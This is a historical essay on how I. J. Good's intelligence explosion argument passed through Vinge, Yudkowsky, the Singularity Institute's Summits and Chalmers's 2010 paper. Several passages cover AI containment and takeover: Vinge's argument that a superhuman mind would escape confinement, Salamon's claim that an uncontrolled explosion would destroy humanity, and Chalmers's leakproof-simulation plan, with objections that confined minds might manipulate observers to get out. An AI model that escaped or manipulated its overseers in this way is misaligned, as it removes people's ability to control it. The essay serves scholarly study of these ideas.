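# How I. J. Good's intelligence explosion argument entered academic philosophy: David Chalmers and the Singularity Institute, 2008 to 2013

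## What Good argued in 1965

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine intelligence that would happen if intelligent machines designed machines more intelligent than themselves, and those machines did the same. The British statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its usual name in a single paragraph of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Between 2008 and 2013, the philosopher David Chalmers recast that paragraph as a formal argument, and other academics replied to it in a journal. Over the same period the Singularity Institute, a small American research charity, explained and defended the idea to a wider public. Good's own version is odder than most later ones and, in one respect, more cautious. He did not use the word "singularity", a later and looser term that some writers use for an intelligence explosion and others use for different things.

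### The author and the paper

Good (1916–2009) trained as a pure mathematician and took his Cambridge doctorate under G. H. Hardy in 1941. On 27 May that year, according to The Guardian's *Irving John "Jack" Good*, he started work on the German naval ciphers in Hut Eight at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre. He was an assistant to Alan Turing there, which he revealed only in 1976. *The Secret Life of I. J. Good* (Zabell, 2023) connects this work with Good's turn to statistics, where he became a leading Bayesian, treating probabilities as degrees of belief to be revised by Bayes' theorem as evidence comes in. He and Turing also talked at Bletchley about intelligent machines and automatic chess players, according to *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from the documentary filmmaker James Barrat's book on the dangers of AI. Good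 moved to Virginia Tech in 1967. He died in April 2009, as philosophers were beginning to take an interest in his paragraph.

The same text of the paper appears under several dates. Good spoke on the subject in Los Angeles in October 1962 and at an engineers' meeting in January 1963. He completed a first draft that April and a slightly amended version in May 1964, so the paper is Good (1964) if dated by completion. It was published in volume 6 of the series *Advances in Computers*, which has a 1965 copyright but is listed under 1966 in the publisher's catalogue. Bibliographies use one year or the other.

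Most of that text is a theory of how the brain remembers and represents meaning, and has nothing to do with runaway machines. The section with the famous paragraph takes up about four pages, while the section on groups of neurons takes up twenty. Good started from the psychologist Donald Hebb's proposal that a thought corresponds to a "cell assembly", a large group of neurons that reverberate together for up to half a second. Good added subassemblies, smaller and more tightly connected groups that typically stay active for about ten seconds after the assembly breaks up and can help set off the next assembly.

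He then treated recall as a kind of library search. The clues that come to mind are like index terms, the sought memory is like a document, and the best system would retrieve the document that is most probable given the terms:

log P(D | W₁, …, Wₘ) = log P(D) + I(D : W₁, …, Wₘ)

Here P(D) is the probability that D is the wanted memory before any clue arrives, and I is the amount of information that the clues W₁ to Wₘ jointly provide about D. The formula is Bayes' theorem in logarithms. When the clues are independent, their contributions add up. Usually they aren't, and Good conjectured that the brain keeps track of the dependencies through the subassemblies that different assemblies share. On this theory, meaning is a way to save space. If people could express every proposition in a hundred sentences, a brain that linked meanings would need only one ten-thousandth as many links as a brain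 that linked sentences.

The brain theory bears on ultraintelligent machines because Good expected the first of them to contain a very large artificial neural network, which its instructors would teach by reward and punishment, much as one teaches a child. The famous paragraph opens the section on what such a machine would be worth, a question Good says in his introduction he will consider because the machine will cost so much. The paragraph does not depend on the brain theory, so a reader who rejected all of Hebb's ideas could still accept it.

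### The passage, clause by clause

Good begins by defining an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The machine must outdo even the best person at every intellectual activity, and by a wide margin. A perfect chess program would not qualify, and neither would a machine that was only as good as a competent scientist at everything. Good offers no test for ultraintelligence and no unit for measuring it.

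Good then adds his key premise, that "the design of machines is one of these intellectual activities". It follows from this and the definition that the machine far surpasses any human at designing machines. The harder part of the argument to accept is the earlier supposition that somebody has built a machine that fits the definition.

Good infers from this that the machine "could design even better machines", but the inference is less strict than it appears. By hypothesis, humans designed the ultraintelligent machine. A designer who surpasses them at everything could presumably have designed it too, and would presumably have produced something superior. That is a sensible expectation, but it assumes that better designers continue to produce better machines at this level of difficulty, as they did at lower ones.

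Good then moves from what the machine *could* do to what *would* happen. Because it could design better machines, there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", a term that Good puts in quotation marks, and human intelligence "would be left far behind". By the explosion he means that the design step repeats, with each machine better than its designer. He doesn't say here how long each round takes, and only the word "explosion" suggests that the process is fast.

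Good's word "unquestionably" applies only to the claim that an explosion follows if there is an ultraintelligent machine. He hedges on whether and when anyone will build one, so it is a mistake to quote the word as part of a forecast. The word is still a surprising one for Good to use. Barrat reports that Good, though an atheist for most of his life, ended up giving a small positive probability to the existence of God, because a Bayesian who starts from zero can never learn otherwise.

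Good then concludes that the first ultraintelligent machine is "the last invention that man need ever make". People might well go on inventing for pleasure, but they would no longer have to, since the machines would do it better. Good limits this claim with a docility condition, that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Good's proviso applies to the claim about the last invention, not to the explosion. His wording does not suggest that a disobedient machine would fail to design better ones. But people would lose the benefit he described, and they might badly need further inventions or be unable to make any.

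Good's condition is also peculiar because it requires the machine itself to explain how to control it once it exists, rather than requiring engineers to know how before they switch it on. Barrat takes this to mean that Good did not think humans would work out the method on their own, which is a fair reading, though Good does not say so explicitly. A machine must already be fairly docile to give honest advice on how to control it, and Good does not explain in the paragraph where that initial docility would come from. Nor does he address the later machines that make up the explosion. The condition concerns the first ultraintelligent machine, whose advice would have to cover designs far more capable than its own.

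Good ends the paragraph by calling it curious that "this point" comes up so seldom outside science fiction, and adds that science fiction is sometimes worth taking seriously. It is not quite clear which point he means. The nearest candidate is the sentence about the last invention and its proviso, but he may mean the whole argument.

Good then discusses a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. This is the only objection to the explosion that he considers in any detail, and it is a good one, because his argument assumes that a machine that could design a better one would do so. He replies that the machine could instead improve itself by gradually acquiring new equipment, until it had changed "out of all recognition". The 1965 paper therefore contains two routes to an explosion, one in which machines build successors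 and another, which appears only in this reply, in which a machine rebuilds itself.

### The claims around it

B. V. Bowden, a British computing pioneer, said on television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since people can make human brains more easily "by the usual method". Good thought this showed that even highly intelligent people can overlook the intelligence explosion. He agreed that a machine with only ordinary human abilities would be a waste of money, but he thought it "fairly probable" that if engineers could build one, they could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost.

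That short estimate is important to the argument. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as far above human level, so someone has to get from a machine of ordinary intelligence to an ultraintelligent one before the explosion can begin. He says human engineers would do this by spending twice as much, but he gives no reason for the factor of two. If the true factor were a thousand, Bowden's objection would regain much of its force, because there would be a long and expensive period in which the machines were poor value.

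Good suggested, half-jokingly, that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a "megakeynes". The economist C. F. Carter had estimated that John Maynard Keynes was worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world, and a megakeynes was a million times that. Good added that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the machine's value might be negative. He weighed a good chance that the human race would survive indefinitely against the possibility that it would "become redundant". He also asked whether a machine might feel pain and whether its owners should dismantle it once it was obsolete.

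Good's 1965 paper opens with a one-sentence paragraph in favor of building the machine: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." He reconsidered this claim in 1998, but in 1965 he stated it without qualification and gave no argument for it there. The nearest he comes to a reason is pages later, where he says that the machines will create social problems but might also solve them, along with the problems already created "by microbes and men". Barrat takes the existing problems to include the nuclear arms race, pollution and war. That guess is plausible for a paper from the early 1960s, but the list is Barrat's. Good's opening sentence does show that he wanted the machine built soon, and he wrote his condition that it be docile as someone urging others to build it.

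Good also concluded that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, but his conditional argument does not depend on that forecast.

In the same sentence of the conclusions, Good repeats that the machine will be the last invention that man need make, on the grounds that it will lead to an intelligence explosion, but he omits the docility condition. He may have thought he didn't need to repeat it. Still, the earliest version of the last-invention claim without this condition is in Good's own paper, some forty-five pages after the original.

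### The explosion before 1965

Good presented the idea as one he had already written about. In the passage he cites three of his earlier pieces: a 1951 review of a book by the computing pioneer D. R. Hartree, a research lecture published by IBM in 1959, and "The social implications of artificial intelligence", a 1962 chapter in *The Scientist Speculates*, which he co-edited.

Of these, the lecture is the most useful to compare with Good's 1965 argument. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) mainly assessed the perceptron, an early artificial neural network by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. He was critical, noting that Rosenblatt seemed to have withdrawn all his theorems, so there was no point in quoting any of them precisely. On the last page before the references, he considered what would happen if such work succeeded. Once there was a machine that was "good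 enough", at a cost of, say, 100 million dollars, people could set it to design a better one. Good thought an "explosion" would "clearly" occur at that point. He predicted that machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and that nobody would have to work.

Good's 1959 argument has the same structure as the 1965 version but differs in several ways. In 1959 the explosion starts with a machine that is good enough at design. This threshold is lower and vaguer than ultraintelligence, and arguably more relevant, since a machine can improve a circuit without being able to write poetry. Good writes of an "explosion" but does not yet call it an "intelligence explosion". He also states the danger openly, saying the outcome may be "a Utopia" or "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handle the problem. He thinks it is important to give them "the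 aim of serving human beings", which makes the designers responsible for building in the right aim. By 1965 he relies instead on the machine being docile enough to explain how to control it.

In 1959 Good also made an argument about speed that does not appear in the 1965 paragraph. He thought that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was near a "critical size", and that there would therefore be only a very short interval between having no very good machine and having a great many exceedingly good ones. He recommended that researchers simulate intelligence on ordinary general-purpose computers, because he thought this would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

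Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain was twenty years away, give or take a factor of one and a half, provided that anyone managed to build one in the next hundred years. Counted from his December 1958 lecture, that range runs from 1972 to the end of 1988.

Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Singularity Institute in 2012 and posted online as lukeprog, compiled a timeline of ideas like Good's in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012). It credits the intelligence explosion to Good's 1959 lecture but lists two precursors. The mathematician John von Neumann held in 1949 that automata below a critical size can only produce simpler automata, but that above that size the process can become "explosive", with each automaton producing others more complex than itself. Turing said in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take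 control.

Good's argument closely resembles von Neumann's, including the idea of a critical size. But von Neumann's subject was the complexity of machines that construct other machines, and he did not say that the offspring would be cleverer designers. Turing predicted that machines would overtake humans, but the lines quoted in the timeline do not describe machines designing machines. Good combined the two ideas into a process that both uses and increases intelligence.

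### What Good left undefended

Good's one-paragraph argument assumes, without defending it, that intelligence comes in amounts, so that one machine can be better than another overall, not just better at some tasks and worse at others. This is harmless in his definition of the first machine, because a machine that is better at everything is better by any measure. The assumption matters for the machines that follow, because Good never says by what measure each new machine is better than the one that designed it.

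Even if every machine designs a better one, an explosion need not follow. Suppose the second machine improves on the first by one unit, the third improves on the second by half a unit, the fourth by a quarter, and so on. Every machine designs a better successor, and this continues forever, yet the total gain never reaches two units. To get an explosion, Good has to assume that the improvements don't shrink too fast and that the rounds of design don't become too slow as the problems get harder. He doesn't state either assumption explicitly in the paragraph. Chalmers later included a premise of this kind in his formal version of the argument.

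Another gap in the argument is that Good's definition compares the machine with "any man", but designing computers takes many people. Good himself expected that the ultraintelligent machine would not reach the drawing board until many people had "talked big" and others had "built small", which describes a research community working over years. The definition guarantees only that the machine would far surpass each member of that community, and such a machine could still accomplish less than all of them together. People might respond by building many copies of the machine, but the conclusion would then also depend on the price of copies.

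Good's own cost estimates raise a problem for his argument. He thought that simulating all the neurons of a brain might cost a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars per neuron, and he doubted that anyone would put up more than a "millikeynes", about a hundred million pounds, before seeing a working machine. The passage treats designing a better machine as if it were the same as having one. Even a brilliant design for the second machine would have needed money, components and a factory, and Good does not say who would supply them or how long that would take.

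## How the Singularity Institute took up Good's argument, up to the 2009 Summit

### Two ways of quoting Good

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, told a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993 that people would create a greater-than-human intelligence within about thirty years. He called this event the Singularity and quoted Good as someone who had seen it coming. The quotation in *Technological Singularity* (Vinge 1993) includes Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine, his premise that designing machines is an intellectual activity, and his conclusions that an intelligence explosion would follow and that the first such machine would be the last invention people need to make. It also includes his condition that the machine be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

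After an ellipsis, Vinge added a sentence from Good's conclusions, which forecast that someone would probably build such a machine within the twentieth century and that it would be the last invention man need make. Good left the condition out there, so Vinge's readers saw the last-invention claim twice in what looks like a single passage, once with the condition and once without.

Vinge thought Good had "captured the essence of the runaway" but had stopped short of its worst consequences. Vinge wrote that people could no more use such a machine as a tool than rabbits or chimpanzees can use people as theirs. This is a little unfair to Good, who had written about human extermination in 1959 and had wondered in 1965 whether people would become redundant. It is fairer as a comment on the paragraph alone, where Good imagines a machine far more intelligent than any human and then expects it to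 give helpful advice.

Vinge also doubted that anyone could keep such a machine under control. He quoted Good's condition in full and gave two reasons to expect that nobody would meet it. The first was that confinement would fail. The nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler had argued that people could confine superhuman devices and still use their results safely. Vinge replied that a person locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly would surely find a way out within some years of the prisoner's own time, and that a machine with more than just greater speed would be even harder to hold. The second reason concerned rules built into the machine. Vinge thought that any rules strict enough to work would make it less capable than its unrestricted rivals, and that competition would then favor the rivals.

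Many later writers used a clipped version of the passage, which stops at the last invention and omits the docility condition. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil used it as an epigraph in his influential popular book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), with a full stop where Good has a comma, so readers could not tell from the page that the sentence continued. Kurzweil had probably seen the rest of it. The epigraph just above comes from Vinge's essay, which contains the longer text, and *What is the Singularity?*, a reprint of that essay on a website of Kurzweil's writings, also keeps the condition. The page still included a warning, since the extract from Vinge describes a runaway "beyond any hope of control". On the next page Kurzweil paraphrased Good's idea as machines designing their next generation "without human intervention", a phrase with no counterpart in Good's paragraph.

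It is unclear who first cut the sentence short. Kurzweil's epigraph shows only that the shortened version existed by 2005. An older example could be in an early version of Wikipedia's article on the Singularity or on the Singularity Institute's page "What is the Singularity?", which Yudkowsky (2002) announced in October 2002 in *Major site upgrade at singinst.org*.

In September 2007, a contributor to the technology site Slashdot who posted as runamock used the clipped passage to introduce a news item about the Singularity Summit, the Institute's annual public conference. The item spells the key word "ultra-intelligent", with a hyphen that Kurzweil's epigraph lacks, so the passage may come from another copy.

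The British technologist David Wood did much the same a year later. *Anticipating the singularity* (Wood, 2008) opened with the shortened version of Good's passage, and Wood said that a chill had gone down his spine when he first read it. The piece then covered Vinge, Kurzweil and the growth of computing power, and ended by announcing that October's Summit in San Jose. Wood had supplied Good's passage himself, and the organizers, in the slogan he quoted, promised "the biggest ideas of our time" without mentioning Good.

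### Yudkowsky's three schools

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Institute and worked there as a research fellow, started from an argument about the speed of computers rather than from Good's argument. *The Singularity* (Chalmers 2010) quotes it from an article that Yudkowsky wrote in 1996. The argument doesn't require machines to become more intelligent, only faster. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of work, and that artificial intelligences start doing the work. The first doubling takes two years. They then think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, and the whole infinite series adds up to four years.

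Five years later, Yudkowsky was using "singularity" in Vinge's sense. In his July 2001 mailing-list post *What is the singularity?*, he wrote that the word really meant the arrival of minds that surpass human ones, which would make people's forecasts fail.

By September 2007, Yudkowsky had sided with Good and was dividing ideas about the singularity into three schools. He described the schools at that year's Summit in San Francisco and named Good as the modern initiator of the one concerned with an intelligence explosion. *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?* (Bailey, 2007) puts attendance at about 600. Yudkowsky's written version, *Three Major Singularity Schools* (2007), followed on the Institute's blog and gave each school a modest core claim and a more ambitious strong claim. MIRI, as the Institute has called itself since 2013, dates the post to 30 September.

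| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect | Change follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, so forecasters can date new technologies fairly precisely | Kurzweil, John Smart and, with a question mark, Alvin Toffler |
| Event horizon | Technology will shortly improve on human intelligence, and the future will then differ from the present in kind | Only a mind at least as smart as a superhuman one could say what it would do, so that future is absolutely unpredictable | Vinge |
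| Intelligence explosion | Intelligence is the source of technology, so technology that improves intelligence creates a positive feedback cycle | Each improvement triggers more than one further improvement of similar size on average, and the process reaches superintelligence before it meets physical limits | Good and Yudkowsky |

Yudkowsky's main point was that the core claims support one another while the strong claims tend to conflict. Someone who extends Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to predict the computers of 2099 relies on the strong claim about acceleration. If smarter-than-human machines arrive before then, that forecast contradicts the strong event horizon claim, because it predicts what superhuman minds will do. It also contradicts the strong intelligence explosion claim, under which progress would become much faster than the old curve.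 Yudkowsky's own 1996 argument had started from a curve of this kind.

Yudkowsky also complained that many definitions of the singularity were not part of any argument. One was the moment when technology develops fastest, and he asked what would follow from that. A school of thought, he wrote, needs "an internal structure of argument". Good's paragraph has that structure, with a definition, a premise and a conclusion, which is one reason it suited philosophers better than most of the literature on the singularity.

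The version of Good's argument in the table differs somewhat from his 1965 version, though, because the core claim no longer requires a machine. Yudkowsky's example is a group of people with brain-computer interfaces who use their improved intelligence to design the next generation of interfaces. This makes the argument harder to reject, because someone who doubts that machines can think might still accept that people could enhance themselves. It also shifts the focus from machines building other machines to minds improving themselves, which Good brought up only when he answered the story about the machine that was afraid of losing its job.

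The strong claim adds a condition that Good's paragraph lacks. Each improvement must set off, on average, more than one other of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction. If each set off only half of another on average, a first improvement would lead to just one more in total, however long the process ran. The condition repairs the argument by stating what an explosion requires, but the post gives no evidence that the number is greater than one.

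Yudkowsky listed Good as an advocate without quoting him, and it isn't obvious that Good held the strong claim when he wrote his famous paragraph. He used the word "unquestionably" there, but gave no rate or timescale. His 1959 lecture is better support, because in it he argued for a critical size and a very short transition.

Yudkowsky's list of schools omits control, including Good's condition, because he was sorting claims about whether and how fast intelligence would grow, and left aside what people should do about it. He did have views on that, and the Institute existed largely to promote them.

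### The 2008 chapter and the debate with Hanson

Yudkowsky took the argument to a more academic audience in 2008 with "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter in the Oxford University Press collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He cites Good's paper when he explains that an artificial intelligence might become more intelligent extremely quickly through recursive self-improvement, in which a system improves the abilities it uses to improve itself. For example, a program that is good at writing programs rewrites its own code, becomes better at rewriting code, and does it again.

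The citation is fair, since Good's paper contains the idea, but it shifts the emphasis. Good's 1965 paragraph describes machines designing other machines, while Yudkowsky's chapter describes a single system rewriting itself. Good's name is now associated mainly with the self-rewriting system.

The change eases the difficulty about factories and money that Good had left open, because a program that rewrites itself needs neither as long as it can keep improving on the hardware it already has.

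Wood's post of August 2008 illustrates how large such gains could be with a calculation that Yudkowsky liked to cite, by Geordie Rose of the quantum computing company D-Wave. To factor a 75-digit number, IBM's Blue Gene/L supercomputer of 2007 would need ten years with the best method of 1977, while an Apple II, a home computer of 1977, would need only three years with the method of 2007. On this problem, thirty years of better mathematics had helped more than thirty years of better hardware. But the example was favorable, because factoring is a sharply defined problem on which mathematicians had made great progress, and nobody knew whether general intelligence had similar shortcuts.

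In late 2008 Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson in a long series of blog posts, with guest posts by the economist James Miller and the researcher Carl Shulman. According to the foreword of Hanson and Yudkowsky's collected edition, the main question was whether generally intelligent machines could improve their own capabilities very quickly, an event they nicknamed "foom". Yudkowsky thought that one system might quickly pull far ahead of the rest of the world. Hanson expected improvements to come from many projects that borrowed and bought from one another, so that no single system would get very far ahead.

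Good's paragraph is consistent with either side. Good doesn't say whether the explosion would take a week or a generation, or whether the first ultraintelligent machine would stay ahead of later ones. His phrase "the first ultraintelligent machine" somewhat suggests that one machine matters more than its successors, which is closer to Yudkowsky's picture. But that machine is the first in a series, and Good gives no reason why its owners should keep their lead.

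### The Summits of 2008 and 2009

The 2008 Summit took place in San Jose on 25 October. Wood's announcement named 21 speakers, five of whom he had discussed in his post. Justin Rattner, Intel's chief technology officer, gave a keynote, according to *Video of Intel guy who talks about programmable matter* (2009), a blog post by someone preparing to attend the following year's Summit. There is no good evidence on whether any of the speakers quoted Good.

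In 2009 the Institute moved the Summit to New York. A July press release, republished by the Lifeboat Foundation as *Ray Kurzweil and David Chalmers to Headline Singularity Summit 2009* (2009), gave Chalmers equal billing with Kurzweil. More than 800 people came to the 92nd Street Y on 3 and 4 October to hear over thirty talks and panels. Ross's *Singularity Summit 2009* lists speakers including Yudkowsky, Hanson, the investor Peter Thiel and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. The audience was unlike a typical philosophy audience, and Forbes (2009) reports meeting two hedge fund managers who had flown in from London because they thought the singularity vital to their long-term investments.

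#### Salamon's four claims

Anna Salamon, a researcher at the Institute, gave the opening talk, *Shaping the intelligence explosion*, which used Good's term in its title. A rough live transcript begins with a garbled line that seems to credit the phrase to Good. Salamon then explained it as the idea that intelligence is the source of technology, so smarter designers lead to still smarter designers. This is close to the core claim of Yudkowsky's third school. She also told the audience that she would not discuss Moore's Law or other models of accelerating change, so the division between the schools was by now shaping what the Institute said in public.

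Her first claim was that intelligence can radically transform the world. She compared it to a lever, because an intelligent being may start with very little physical power but can find ways to use that power to obtain more. She described AIXI to suggest how far intelligence might go. AIXI is Hutter's mathematical ideal of an agent that considers every possible pattern, keeps those that fit its observations and predicts from them. She said such an agent could work out the laws of physics from a video clip of the auditorium.

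Salamon called AIXI a theoretical toy and gave a more down-to-earth reason to expect minds well above the human level. She argued that evolution increased intelligence slowly and blindly until humans were just clever enough to build a culture, and culture then took over, so humans are probably near the bottom of the range of general intelligence. This is a reasonable argument that greater intelligence is possible, but it leaves open how hard that would be to achieve. It therefore gives little support to Good's guess that an ultraintelligent machine would cost only twice as much as an ordinary one.

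Salamon did better with another weak point in Good's paragraph, his step from saying that a machine could design a better one to saying that it would. She argued that more intelligence helps with almost any long-term goal. A child who doesn't yet know whether to become a chemist or a doctor still has good reason to get an education. Similarly, a sufficiently capable machine would usually serve its goals best by building a more intelligent system that shared them.

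The difficulty is that the machine would have to know how to make its successor share its goals, which is the same problem people face with the machine. A cautious machine that had not solved this problem might put off building a successor.

Salamon's second claim, that an intelligence explosion may be sudden, filled in some of what Good had left out about copies and costs. The first digital mind may be very hard to make, but the second and third are copies of software. If the first needed a million dollars of computing a day, copies would be scarce. If it could run on an ordinary computer, there could soon be billions, and they could earn money or do AI research themselves. Developers could also edit digital minds precisely and test a change in minutes, whereas raising a human takes about twenty years. These points make a fast explosion easier to imagine, but as her example shows, a great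 deal depends on what the first digital mind costs to run, which nobody could know in 2009.

The third claim was that an uncontrolled explosion would kill everyone and destroy almost everything that people value. (The rough transcript has "would" in one place and "could" in another, so it is unclear which she meant.) Salamon argued that a powerful intelligence, even if it was not hostile, would rearrange its surroundings to suit its goals, and that for most goals the present arrangement of matter, including people, is not the best one. She compared people to an old Apple computer that still works but takes up metal and desk space its owner could put to better use. She also doubted that the machines would keep humans as trading partners, since a superintelligence could design better ones.

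Salamon's fourth claim was that a controlled intelligence explosion could save everything people care about. Good had expected the machine, once it existed, to tell people how to keep it under control. She thought that would be far too late, like trying to control an atomic bomb in the middle of the explosion. The designers would have to decide beforehand what kind of explosion to release and get it right the first time. But she said they would need only one mind whose behavior they could predict, just as a bridge builder needs to predict the behavior of the bridge being built, not of every possible bridge.

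Salamon kept Good's intelligence explosion but reversed his order of events, putting the solution to control before the machine. This was closer to Good's view in 1959, when he wanted people to give machines the aim of serving human beings. Her ideas were not new for the Institute, and Khan, who had talked with her before, wrote in *Singularity Summit 2009* that he found the talk "not too surprising".

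#### Chalmers's leakproof singularity

David Chalmers was a professor at the Australian National University, known for his work on consciousness. Later on the first day, he gave a talk titled "Simulation and the Singularity". A reviewer for The New Atlantis called it "far and away the best talk of the day", and Wood, who was in the audience, agreed.

The most detailed account of the talk is Wood's *The Leakproof Singularity and Simulation* (2009). It reports that Chalmers brought a philosopher's clarity to an argument that Good had first expressed in 1965, and then quotes the clipped version. Chalmers may have shown that version on a slide, since his published paper opens with it. But the quotation matches the one in Wood's own post of August 2008 word for word, so Wood may have pasted it from there. His report is good evidence that Chalmers presented the argument as Good's, but weak evidence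 of the exact words on the screen.

Chalmers divided the argument into stages: AI, at the human level; AI+, above it; and AI++, far above it. According to the blog post *David Chalmers* (2009), one attendee found all of this plausible except the assumption that AI+ could be built at all. The attendee's objection was that human-level intelligence might be the highest possible. Good's paragraph does not answer this objection, because it begins by supposing that the ultraintelligent machine exists.

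Chalmers tried to answer it by asking which methods of making intelligence could keep working beyond the human level. He thought direct programming was "really hard" and machine learning "still hard". Copying a human brain in a computer might yield human-level intelligence, but he thought this method was not extendible, presumably because a faithful copy of a brain is no cleverer than the original. He thought simulated evolution was more promising. In this method, programs compete in a virtual world and the most intelligent survive. Evolution had already produced human intelligence once, and people could run it faster and select for intelligence deliberately. Simulated evolution doesn't need a machine to design AI+, so it could lead to the point where Good's argument begins to apply. According to Popular Science's account of the talk, *Singularity Summit 2009* (2009), the simulated minds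 would then create still smarter ones inside their own world.

In an extract that Ross reprints, the magazine's reporter noticed that this could fail, because the first machine to surpass humans might use its extra foresight to see that creating something greater than itself was a bad idea, and stop. Good had come across the same worry in a science fiction story.

Chalmers also drew on simulated evolution for a safety proposal, which he called a leakproof singularity. People would create artificial minds only inside simulated worlds, give them no input from outside and proceed slowly. People could watch the minds, but the minds must learn nothing about their observers, or they might manipulate someone into letting them out. Wood quotes him as saying that the key was "preventing information from leaking in".

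This safeguard is almost the opposite of Good's, which required people to talk to the machine so that it could explain how to control it. Chalmers wanted to avoid any such conversation. His plan also faces Vinge's argument that a fast enough mind would escape from any confinement, although Vinge's argument concerns a mind that already knows there is an outside world.

Readers of Wood's report raised further objections. Martin Budden recalled the security expert Bruce Schneier's maxim that anyone can design a cipher they cannot break themselves, and suspected that the same was true of simulated worlds. The first sign that the inhabitants had overtaken their makers might be that they escaped. Darren Reynolds pointed out that a simulation that released no information would be useless. Chalmers did allow people to look in, but this only partly answers Reynolds's objection. Anything useful that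 people learned from watching would change what they did, and if they then adjusted the simulation, its inhabitants could notice the change.

### From the Summit to the paper

In the first note to the published paper, Chalmers says that these ideas had interested him since he was a student, and that he first heard explicitly of the "singularity" in 1997. He says the invitation to speak at the 2009 Summit in New York "spurred" him to think further. He thanks people at the Summit for discussion and several others for comments on the paper, including Michael Vassar, who had introduced the Summit for the Institute, and Shulman, who had contributed to the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky.

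Chalmers had been interested in the subject for at least twelve years, so the Institute's invitation explains the timing of his work on it better than it explains his interest. But he had not published on the subject before the Institute asked him to speak, so the Institute had a direct part in bringing Good's argument into academic philosophy.

According to the same note, he then gave talks on the argument at West Point, the City University of New York, New York University, Delhi, the Australian National University, Tucson, Oxford and the University of New South Wales. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the Oxford Centre for Neuroethics jointly organized the Oxford lecture on 10 May 2010. Anders Sandberg, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, had also spoken at the New York Summit. By the time of the Oxford lecture, the talk had the same title as the paper, and the title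 no longer mentioned simulation.

The abstract in Oxford Martin School's *The Singularity* (2010) treats the singularity and "I.J. Good's 'intelligence explosion'" as two names for the rapid transition from greater-than-human artificial intelligence to superintelligence. But Good's explosion begins later, with a machine that already far surpasses every human, whereas Chalmers's begins as soon as a machine is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. Chalmers's explosion therefore includes the progress from just above human intelligence to far above it, which Good had assigned to human engineers with twice the budget.

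## Chalmers's 2010 paper: the argument as premises and conclusion

The paper that grew out of these talks fills 59 pages of the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. Chalmers acknowledged that other people, mostly outside universities, had discussed its main themes many times before. He wanted to analyze those themes philosophically, strengthen their foundations if he could, and bring them to the attention of philosophers and scientists. He promised no knockdown arguments. He wrote out the case as premises and a conclusion so that anyone who disliked the conclusion could see what they had to deny and what would follow from denying it. The journal printed a call for responses immediately after the paper.

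Chalmers does not seem to have got the idea of an intelligence explosion from Good. In a 2012 reply to commentators, he recalls thinking about it in the early 1990s, as a graduate student in Douglas Hofstadter's AI laboratory at Indiana University. He felt at the time that he had thought of it himself, though he suspects that others had influenced him. He already knew *Mind Children*, a 1988 book by the roboticist Hans Moravec that discusses the idea. He found the word "singularity" in 1997 on the website of Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Institute that invited him to its Summit in 2009.

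On the paper's opening page, Chalmers credits Good with "the basic argument" and quotes the shortened version of his passage. He then restates the reasoning and closes the gap in Good's step from the first machine to better ones. He argues that a machine more intelligent than humans will be better than humans at designing machines, so it can design one more intelligent than any that humans can design. If humans designed the first machine, it is itself one of the machines humans can design, so it can design one more intelligent than itself. The same goes for the next machine. If every machine does what it is capable of, the result is a series of ever more intelligent machines.

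Chalmers also defines "singularity", a word Good had not used. Some people use it loosely, for accelerating change with unpredictable consequences, and others very strictly, for a point at which speed and intelligence become infinite. Chalmers takes the core sense to be an explosion that happens through the mechanism Good described, with or without any infinity. He cites Yudkowsky's three schools, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007) had published on its blog, and in effect sides with the intelligence explosion school. In 1997 he had been fascinated by the thought that all of human history might converge on a single point, and in 2012 he was a little disappointed that this idea had receded, though his own definition had contributed to that.

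### The speed explosion

The idea of convergence belongs to what Chalmers calls a "speed explosion", in which machines become faster without becoming any more intelligent. Yudkowsky's 1996 argument about ever-quicker doublings is the short version. Chalmers credits the original to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, had used two equations:

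dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

Here c is the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines, with the human community at the start set to 1. The amount of computing power that a dollar buys is x, also set to 1 at the start, and R is the rate of spending on artificial researchers. The first equation means that the community grows faster when money buys more computing. The second means that computing becomes cheaper faster when the community is larger. Solomonoff set A at 0.1733, so that a community of constant size would double the computing power per dollar every four years. Together the equations give:

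dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

In the equations, the community becomes infinitely large after a finite time because the growth rate depends on the square of c. If people each year spend a tenth of what it would initially cost to match the whole human community with machines, this takes about eleven years. If they spend a hundredth, it takes a little over twenty-one, so cutting the budget tenfold only roughly doubles the wait. Solomonoff thought the infinity meant that the equations would break down before then, but he still considered at least a hundredfold growth likely in the eleven years.

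The machines in these equations don't have to be more intelligent than a human scientist. They only become cheaper and more numerous, so the model describes growth in the number of researchers at least as much as growth in the speed of thought. Chalmers notes that Solomonoff also covers what one might call a "population explosion".

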